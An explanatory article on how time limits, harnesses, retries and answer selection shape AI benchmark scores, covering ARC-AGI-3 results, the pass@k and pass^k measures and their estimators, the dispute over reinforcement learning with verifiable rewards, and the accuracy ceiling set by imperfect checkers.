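# How time limits, retries and reliability shape claims about what AI can do

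## What a capability score depends on

Most claims about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The same system can score very differently depending on the test conditions, such as how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, according to *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. That score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, it scored 70.3%, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

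The games were equally hard in both cases. Each game shows the player a grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions without stating the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline. A model scores 100% only if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Because a model also loses points for finishing a level in more actions than the baseline, a score of 70.3% does not mean that it solved seven games in ten.

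### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and companies charge by the token. In the two earlier ARC benchmarks, the model only received a puzzle and returned an answer. ARC-AGI-3 needs an AI agent, which is a model that works in a loop, taking an action, reading what happened and choosing the next action. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. It passes the model's actions to the outside world, gives the model any tools it may use, and determines how much of the past the model can see at each step.

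That last job had a large effect on the ARC-AGI-3 scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI looked into it after the model scored only 7.8% on the unpublished games that ARC Prize keeps for official tests. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that after every move, the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning, the working text it writes before acting. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can keep working. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth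 as many tokens.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a computer program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With this harness and no retraining, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had scored 13.3%, reached 95.35% on the public games. That figure includes second attempts at games where the first had gone badly.

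GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, showed the same kind of gap in September, scoring 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July experiment, but it scored only 38.3%, about 60 points below Astra's score on the adapted harness. Most of that difference probably comes from Astra being a newer model. Sol played the public games, which are harder than the unpublished ones on which ARC Prize tested Astra, but ARC Prize accepts a difference of only up to 15 points between the two sets as normal.

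According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison by giving every model the same minimal interface and letting it decide what to keep in its notes. The "Provider Adapter" harness shows how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. The choice of harness can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Faisal reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, about eleven points above GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead in ARC Prize's list, where its score comes from the adapter and Fable's 97.72% apparently does too.

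GPT-6 Astra's best score with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best score on the standard harness, so higher spending does not explain the adapter's better results. The harness also changed how much the score depended on reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model thinks before it acts. Across the six effort levels ARC Prize tested, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Extra reasoning therefore appears to help this model a lot in the standard runs and very little in the adapter runs.

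### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

A run is one try at a task, from a fresh start to a final result. Two runs can end differently even when the model, harness and task are the same.

Part of the reason is that models generate text by sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different word in an agent's plan may lead it to open a different file, get a different error message and spend the next hour on a different idea. Operators can set the software to take the most likely token every time, which removes most of this randomness. Some usually remains because rounding in the arithmetic on shared servers can vary with the load, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

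An agent that is nearly always right at each step can still often fail at a long task, because small chances of error add up. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and at each step the agent has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake it cannot repair. Its chance of finishing is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 200 steps, it is 13%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes.

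The agent's environment also changes. A button moves on a website, a server responds slowly, or a colleague edits the file the agent was about to change. Customers vary too, and one may give the order number in the first message while another gives it after three questions and then wants something else. Some benchmarks use a second language model to play the customer, and sampling makes that model's behaviour vary as well.

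ARC-AGI-3 leaves most of this out, because its games are deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result, and no customer is involved. Any variation should come mainly from the model. ARC Prize bases each published score on a single run. For GPT-6 Astra on the adapter, the "high" effort setting scored 99.9% and "max" scored 98.6%, but with one run of each, we can't tell whether "high" is better or the difference is due to chance. The gap between the harnesses is much harder to attribute to chance, since the adapter was ahead by at least 35 points at all six settings.

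### The conditions behind a score

A reader needs to know the model, the harness and six other things before a score can support a claim that a system "can do" something.

| Condition | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Time or token limit | At what point did the run stop, finished or not? |
| Number of attempts | How many runs did the system get at each task? |
| Rule for choosing among attempts | Who or what picked the attempt that counted? |
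| Feedback during the run | Did the system learn whether its answer was right while it could still change it? |
| Human help | Did anyone correct the system, restart it or reset the scene? |
| Required success rate | How often must the system succeed to count as able? |

Limits can be set in hours, tokens, steps or dollars. A system that reaches its limit normally fails the task, even if it was making progress. ARC Prize, for example, says in the notes to its *Leaderboard* that when a model did not produce full output, it marked the remaining tasks as incorrect. Such a failure is weak evidence that the model could not have done the task. The published limit may also differ from the real one, so the amount a tester actually spent is a better guide. ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of each run on the unpublished games at $10,000, but all twelve costs it published for GPT-6 Astra are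 higher, the lowest being $17,332.

A capability score depends on how many attempts the system gets. With more tries, a system is more likely to succeed at least once (pass@k, for k tries) and less likely to succeed every time (pass^k), so the same agent can look stronger or weaker as k grows, depending on the measure. But a success among several tries is useful only to someone who can recognise it. That requires a verifier, which is whatever decides whether an attempt is correct. For code the verifier is often a test suite, for a formal proof it is a proof-checking program, and for a business report it may have to be a person. In ARC-AGI-3 the game registers whether the player has finished a level.

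Zeng and colleagues disclose how they reached their best score, about 99% on the public games. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, then ran a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, on each game where Opus scored below 80, and kept the higher of the two scores. This is not improper and may be a sensible way to save money, but it requires knowing the score of the first attempt, which the models in these tests never see. Someone facing a new problem with no score available would need another way to tell a poor attempt from a good one. A milder form of selection is common in published results. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two headline figures are each the best of six effort settings.

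Feedback is easy to overlook because every agent gets some. The task itself usually supplies it, as when a crashed program returns an error message or an ARC-AGI-3 player sees the new grid and current level number after each action. With oracle feedback, the tester tells the model during the test whether its submitted answer is right. A model that is told its answer is wrong can submit another, so its final score partly reflects how many guesses it had. This is realistic for a task like trying passwords, where a person learns at once which one works, but less so for drafting a contract, where a lawyer may wait years to find out about a bad clause.

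Human help can range from restarting a frozen program to doing most of the thinking. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced working with Anthropic's model Claude. The theorem is proved regardless of who did which part, but a claim about what Claude can do alone depends on that division of work. So would a forecast of what the model might do for someone with no mathematical training.

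Whether a system "can" do a task also depends on how often it must succeed, which ordinary language leaves vague for people as well as AI. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, while OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The two figures are compatible, because the first is about whether people can solve a game at all and the second is about how completely and efficiently a typical person plays it. About 500 members of the public took part, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so the baseline excludes those who gave up on that level.

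### Two opposite errors

A score depends on so many conditions that people can misread it in either direction. They may assume that a result achieved with many attempts and a reliable way of picking the best one reflects everyday performance. A business would make this mistake if it read the 99% reported by Zeng and colleagues as the success rate it could expect from Claude on an unfamiliar problem. Researchers at Princeton University who study AI agent evaluation have been prominent in warning about this mistake, and they want tests to show how consistently an agent behaves as well as its average success rate.

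People may also mistake a result obtained under restrictive conditions for the limit of what a model can do. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% seemed to show how well the model could learn a new game, until a change of harness tripled its score on the public set. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is mainly concerned with this second error. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that fixed limits on computation can hide much of what newer agents can do.

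Whether a test condition is generous or tight depends on the intended use. The adapted harness uses retained reasoning and compaction, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In this respect it is closer than ARC Prize's standard harness to what an ordinary customer gets, though it may look like special treatment. Neither test is close to ordinary use in other respects. ARC Prize cautions that the games have a narrow scope and fixed mechanics, unlike most of the real world, and one run per setting is weak evidence of how the next run would go. A company that wants an agent to process invoices unattended needs to know how often it will fail, while an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

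## Scoring one success in k tries or k successes in a row

The attacker and the company need different measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs succeed. When k is 1, both equal pass@1, the average chance that a single run succeeds.

For a single task, both measures follow from the agent's success rate p if the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the others. All k runs succeed with probability p^k. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time therefore has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, and a pass^5 of 0.8^5, or 32.8%.

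Repeated runs can easily stop being independent. An agent that reads its failed attempt before trying again has a different chance of success the second time, and a server fault can spoil all five runs at once. The formulas apply to separate runs that each start fresh.

### Where the measures come from

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made it widely known. That paper introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives the right results. Codex, then an OpenAI model for writing Python, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Repeated sampling made sense there because the tests could identify a working program, and because programmers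 also go through several versions before their code works.

The paper prints three example problems on which a single Codex sample had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of passing. With 100 samples, Codex is practically certain to produce at least one correct program for each of the first two problems, and has about a 39% chance of doing so for the third.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer service. In the benchmark, an agent for a shop or an airline talks to a customer played by a second language model, looks up and changes database records, and has to follow a written company policy. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. A real customer whose order the agent gets wrong is not helped by the fact that another run would have succeeded. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues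 repeated each task with the same instructions to the simulated customer, whose wording varied from run to run.

### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

A tester does not know p. What the tester has is n runs at a task, c of which succeeded. Imagine drawing k of those n runs at random without putting any back, and write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n,k) possible draws, C(n−c,k) contain only failures and C(c,k) contain only successes. This gives the two standard estimators:

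pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

To score a whole benchmark, the tester computes the value for each task and averages the results. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task and k is 5, there are 252 possible draws of five runs. Only 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22.2%. Every draw includes at least one success because only two runs failed, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

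The estimators are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, though any one estimate can be some way off. Any particular set of k runs has probability p^k of containing only successes. The estimator of pass^k is the share of all sets of k runs that contain only successes, so its expected value is also p^k. Similarly, the expected share of sets with only failures is (1 − p)^k, and subtracting it from 1 gives pass@k. Chen and colleagues derive the pass@k result algebraically from the binomial distribution.

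Putting the observed rate c/n into the simple formulas, instead of counting, gives a biased estimate. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a popular explainer, gives (c/n)^k as the formula for pass^k. This is equivalent to drawing runs with replacement, so one lucky run can count several times. If an agent's true success rate is 80% and many testers each run it ten times, their values of (c/n)^5 will average about 40.6%, although the true pass^5 is 32.8%. The error shrinks as n grows, and it is under half a percentage point in the explainer's own example, which uses 100 runs.

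The shortcut underestimates pass@k. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even with more than five times as many samples as k, so a tester could raise a model's score just by sampling more. They generated 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

### When some tasks are harder than others

Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formulas gives wrong results when tasks differ in difficulty, and the errors can be very large.

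METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts the model will succeed at a given rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the horizon at a 50% rate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near that length (90 minutes to 3 hours for a human expert), GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume a 50% success rate in the mixed group, the averages for ten runs are as follows.

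| Tasks | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third that always succeeds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Third that never succeeds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed third (assumed rate) | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Average over all three groups | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| If every task had a 50% rate | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Allowing ten tries helps only with the third of tasks that the agent solves some of the time, since more tries don't help with tasks it never solves. The tasks it always solves keep pass^10, which requires success on all ten tries, from falling further.

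"Always" and "never" are less certain than they sound, because METR runs each task only six times. A task with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of passing all six runs, so some of the "always" tasks probably fail sometimes. If every task in that group had a true success rate of 90%, pass^10 for the full set would be about 12% instead of 33%. Six runs per task are enough to show that tasks vary greatly in difficulty, but not to establish what the results would be over ten or a hundred runs.

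The direction of the error is the same for any mixture of tasks. Let m be the average of the tasks' success rates, which is pass@1. For k of 2 or more, the curve p^k bends upwards between 0 and 1, so it never falls below its tangent line at m:

p^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(p − m)

Now average both sides over all the tasks. The average of p − m is zero, so the last term disappears, leaving the average of p^k, which is pass^k, on the left and m^k on the right. Pass^k is therefore at least m^k. Applying the same argument to the failure rates, 1 − p, shows that the average of (1 − p)^k is at least (1 − m)^k, and so pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − m)^k. Since adding tries can never lower pass@k or raise pass^k, everything fits into one line:

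m^k ≤ pass^k ≤ pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

The outer values are exact only if every task has the same success rate. With k = 2, the gap at each end is exactly the variance of the agent's success rates across tasks, so readers can calculate that variance from pass@1 and pass^2. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the agent has any chance of completing, and pass^k approaches the share it never fails.

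Measured results lie far from the extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), agents tried each of the 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified ten times. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If all the repairs had been equally hard for it, five tries would have solved about 88% of them, but its measured pass@5 was 52.9%. Measured pass^k is instead higher than equal difficulty would predict, both on SWE-bench Verified and on τ-bench. The same is true in *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks include writing tests and answering questions about large bodies of code.

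| Agent and benchmark | k | Pass@1 | Measured pass^k | Pass^k if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, τ-bench (retail) | 8 | 61.2% | under 25% | 2.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE Atlas | 3 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |

These agents were unreliable, but much of the unreliability was concentrated in particular tasks.

### What a large k stops measuring

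Someone who guesses at random on a question with four options is right 25% of the time. With ten guesses, the chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. A pass@10 of 94% on such a test would therefore not be evidence of knowledge. The same guesser's pass^10, the chance of being right all ten times, is about one in a million.

Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended questions, but still possible. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that AI researchers often use as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. Language models guess less blindly, but they can still reach a correct number through faulty reasoning. Code is harder to get right by luck, because a program has to pass all of its tests.

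Large values of k also hide differences in how often a model succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries has a pass@256 above 99.999%, and so does a model that solves it every time. Pass^k has a similar weakness because its scores approach zero as k grows. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a pass^1000 of only 0.004%, which is hard to tell from the score of a much worse agent.

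The best settings also depend on k. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. A developer who quotes the best pass@1 and the best pass@100 may be quoting scores from two different set-ups, which no user would get at once.

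### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In 2025, these properties of pass@k became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method AI companies use to train models to reason. A model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of solution that led to correct answers more likely. This clearly raises pass@1, but researchers disagreed about whether it also gives a model new abilities or only makes it succeed more often at problems it could already solve occasionally.

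*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning to their base models on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

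A hypothetical example shows how such a crossover can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues' accuracy figures for one model on Minerva follow this pattern, with more problems near 100% after training and more at zero.

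To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved, those with success rates below 5%. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On the 2024 AIME, the count was five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. They saw the same crossover in code, where guessing is much less of a worry. They also tested distillation, in which a small model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, and this did raise pass@k above the base model's at every k. This control shows that their method can detect a gain in ability.

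Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k counts base models' correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is wrong. They proposed CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning), which counts a solution only if the answer is correct and another language model approves the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every k up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the benchmark's physics problems and free-form answers, which the training had not covered.

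The reply depends on the judge, and a later audit found the judge unreliable. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. The judge model that Wen and colleagues had used approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. When the auditors changed only the final answer, it still approved 71%. They did not check by hand how much each changed number affected later steps, so some of the changes may have done little damage. Even so, a judge that accepts most wrong answers cannot show that one model reasons better than another. The audit does not settle whether the trained models reason better. CoT-Pass@k also adds little on newer models, since its average gap from pass@64 fell from 19.7 points on an older generation to 4.1 on the current one.

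*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tracked individual problems instead of the average. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable early on, but the model stopped solving a larger number that had been solvable before. Chen, Zheng and colleagues explain that training usually samples only about eight solutions per problem, and a problem with even one success among the eight probably already has a pass@256 near 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it makes the model's solutions less varied. When they trained only on problems with no success among the eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

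*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports similar gains and losses. After training with a standard method, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, but it gained 5.4%. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that learning hard problems can widen the range of problems a model solves but also make it forget easier ones. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) treats a crossover as a sign of how training shifts success from some problems to others, not as proof of a fixed ceiling.

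Yue and colleagues' measurements have held up better than their broadest conclusion. Standard training reduced how many problems these models could solve in hundreds of tries, but that average can fall even when there are real gains on some problems. It is also hard to tell whether a problem is newly solvable. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each try has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 tries, so a problem that seems new may be one that the base model could solve very rarely. For a user with ten tries the distinction hardly matters, because raising the success rate per try from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the chance of at least one success from 1% to 65%. Most of these experiments used open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer and concentrated on mathematics, so they are weak evidence about today's leading models.

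### Drafts and customers

A programmer who asks for ten drafts of a function and keeps one that passes the tests gets the model's pass@10 success rate, as long as the tests can identify a correct version. Because tasks differ in difficulty, each failed draft is evidence that the task is beyond the model. In the example based on METR's thirds, the first draft has a 50% chance of success. After five failures, the task is almost certainly one the model never completes, and the chance that a sixth draft works is only about 1.5%, compared with 50% if every task had a 50% success rate.

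When k counts customers instead of attempts, the result depends on whether they all make the same request. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives the example of an airline agent that handles 70% of rebooking requests correctly, and calculates a 34.3% chance that it handles three in a row correctly. If three travellers make separate requests, picked at random from everything customers ask for, that figure is correct even if some requests are harder than others. Pass^3 instead measures how often the agent succeeds on all three attempts at the same request. If every request has a 70% success rate, pass^3 is also 34.3%. If the agent always succeeds on 70% of requests and always fails on the other 30%, pass^3 and pass@3 are both 70%, because retrying never changes the result.

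In both cases, about 300 of every 1,000 travellers would need help from a person. In the second case, the airline could find out which types of request fail and send those requests straight to its staff.

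## Finding the correct attempt and paying for the failed ones

A user who needs a single answer benefits from a high pass@k only by picking a run that succeeded. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on AI search agents, splits the result into two factors:

accuracy of the chosen answer = pass@k × chance of choosing a correct answer when there is one

Picking one of the k runs at random gives the pass@1 success rate, however large k is. Retrying therefore helps only to the extent that the method for choosing a run does better than chance.

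### Who or what does the choosing

The most dependable way to find the correct attempt is to use an exact checker, though few tasks have one. Lean, a language for formal proofs, comes with a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. An agent can try a thousand times with almost no risk that an invalid proof gets through, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

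For software the usual selector is a test suite. A program that goes wrong only on inputs the tests do not try still passes.

A majority vote takes the most common final answer. It needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, and it works only when the model's most common answer is the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 30% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 40%. Pass@100 is practically 100%, but a vote over 100 runs will usually pick the wrong answer, and adding runs makes that more likely.

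A language model can also judge each answer, either by accepting or rejecting it or by giving it a score. Models trained to give scores are called reward models. Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they all tend to accept the same plausible mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges.

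People are slow and expensive checkers, and they disagree. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken. The engineers sent tasks they disagreed on for further review, which adds to the cost of checking.

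### Ten thousand samples and one answer

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much retries help with a perfect selector and with ordinary ones. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from language models on tasks in mathematics, coding and formal proof. The share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing as the number of samples rose over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, they stopped at 250 attempts to save money. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of those problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

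The paper tested three ways of selecting an answer to mathematics word problems, which had no automatic checker: a majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on problems from the MATH benchmark, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems for which a method selected a correct answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Selection accuracy levelled off at around 100 samples in these experiments, though the paper's abstract says several hundred.

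Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to easier school problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. This suggests that the rare correct answers were not just lucky guesses, and that a better selector could have used the reasoning to identify them.

The 56% on SWE-bench Lite needs a different caution, because SWE-bench takes many of its tests from the code change that originally fixed the problem. A developer with an open bug doesn't have those tests yet and would have to choose among 250 patches some other way.

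Selectors have improved since, but unevenly. Iyengar compared several on answers from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Weaver, a score that combines the outputs of many imperfect judges, picked a correct answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for a simple accept-or-reject judge. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver picked a correct answer about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a model judge.

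The value of more judging also depended on the subject. On MATH-500, replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine barely changed the results, because the acceptance rate rose for wrong answers (from 50.7% to 53.4%) as well as right ones (from 93.1% to 95.5%). On GPQA, the same change added 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidates. With plenty of candidates, extra votes make the accepted answers more accurate only if they raise the acceptance rate for right answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones.

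Agents also struggle to identify the correct attempt among their own runs. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) had agents choose among several of their own runs on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. More runs raised pass@k, but the accuracy of the agents' choices consistently fell short of it. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the gap may have changed size, but pass@k still doesn't indicate how well a current agent chooses.

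### Submission limits in programming contests

Programming contests clearly show the difference between generating and choosing, because a contestant can write any number of programs in private but submit only some. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's AlphaCode, which wrote up to a million programs per problem. The system discarded about 99% of them because they failed the example tests in the problem statement. It then ran the rest on invented inputs and grouped those that behaved alike, to avoid wasting submissions on programs that did the same thing.

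In ten contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% with at most ten submissions per problem, and used 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit, it ranked in the top 48.8% and used 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Making twelve times as many submissions per solved problem therefore improved its ranking by about five and a half percentage points. The rankings include the contests' penalties for wrong submissions.

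The submission limit mattered far more at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a school programming contest. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a system called o1-ioi that generated thousands of candidate programs for each of the six problems of 2024, but the contest allowed only 50 submissions per problem.

| System | Submissions per problem | How it chose them | Score out of 600 |
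|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Tests, grouping and a learned score | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation spent | 395.64 |

With 50 well-chosen submissions, o1-ioi placed in the 49th percentile. With 10,000, it would have reached the roughly 360 points needed for a gold medal. o3, its successor, passed the gold threshold within the 50-submission limit, using a much cruder rule to choose from about 1,000 candidates per problem. o3 now did part of the checking during the run, often writing a slow but simple program to test the answers of its fast one.

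More recent systems respect the limit of 50 submissions, but that limit is a poor guide to how many attempts they had. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) used grouping and ranking to choose its 50 submissions for the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a live run at IOI 2026 that followed the human contestants' rules on time, internet access and submissions. In its final round, the system generated 1,000 solutions and submitted the ten it ranked highest. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which tests an AI code reviewer on the same contest, states explicitly that only programs sent to the contest judge count toward the 50, while drafts and AI reviews do not.

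A submission also gives the system feedback. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the system worked on each part of an IOI 2025 problem for up to 50 rounds, writing 40 candidate programs per round with access to the official verdicts on its earlier submissions. Such oracle feedback also raised scores in a study by AISI. The contest rules permit it, and human contestants get it too, but most working programmers have no official judge to check their programs.

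### The ceiling set by a faulty checker

When a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, retries stop helping at a level that depends on how often it does so. Suppose each run is right with probability p. The checker accepts every right answer, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The user runs the agent until the checker accepts something. Each run then has three possible outcomes:

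- a right answer that the checker accepts, with probability p
- a wrong answer that the checker accepts, with probability (1 − p)f
- a wrong answer that the checker rejects, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f)

After a rejection the user starts again with the same chances as before, so only an acceptance ends the search. The chance that the accepted answer is right is the probability of a right acceptance divided by the probability of any acceptance:

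p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of retries does not appear in the formula, so raising the limit from 50 tries to 50,000 does not change the result. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the user gets a right answer 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or 69%, of the time with this checker, even though pass@50 for the same agent is 99.5%.

If the user gives up after k tries, the chance of ending with a right answer is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that the checker has accepted something by then, 1 − ((1 − p)(1 − f))^k. After ten tries in this example, the user has a right answer in 55% of cases, a wrong one in 25%, and no answer in the rest.

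The ceiling falls steeply as tasks get harder.

| Success rate of a single run | Ceiling if f = 5% | Ceiling if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% |

If an agent can never do a task, any answer the checker accepts is wrong. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 5%), it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one in 50 tries.

Iyengar gives a more general formula for checkers that also reject some right answers. If the checker accepts a right answer with probability τ, the ceiling is τp / (τp + (1 − p)f). Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 in the example reduces the ceiling from 69% to 53%, because each time the checker rejects a right answer, a later wrong one may be accepted instead. With an exact checker, f is zero and the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero, so rejecting right answers only makes the search take longer.

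The formula treats f as fixed for a given task and model, and in practice it varies with both. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for several models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They used the original tests as the checker, and much larger test suites to find out which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program turned decimal numbers into whole numbers, and the original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. For some weaker models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-try success rate, so no number of retries could have closed the gap.

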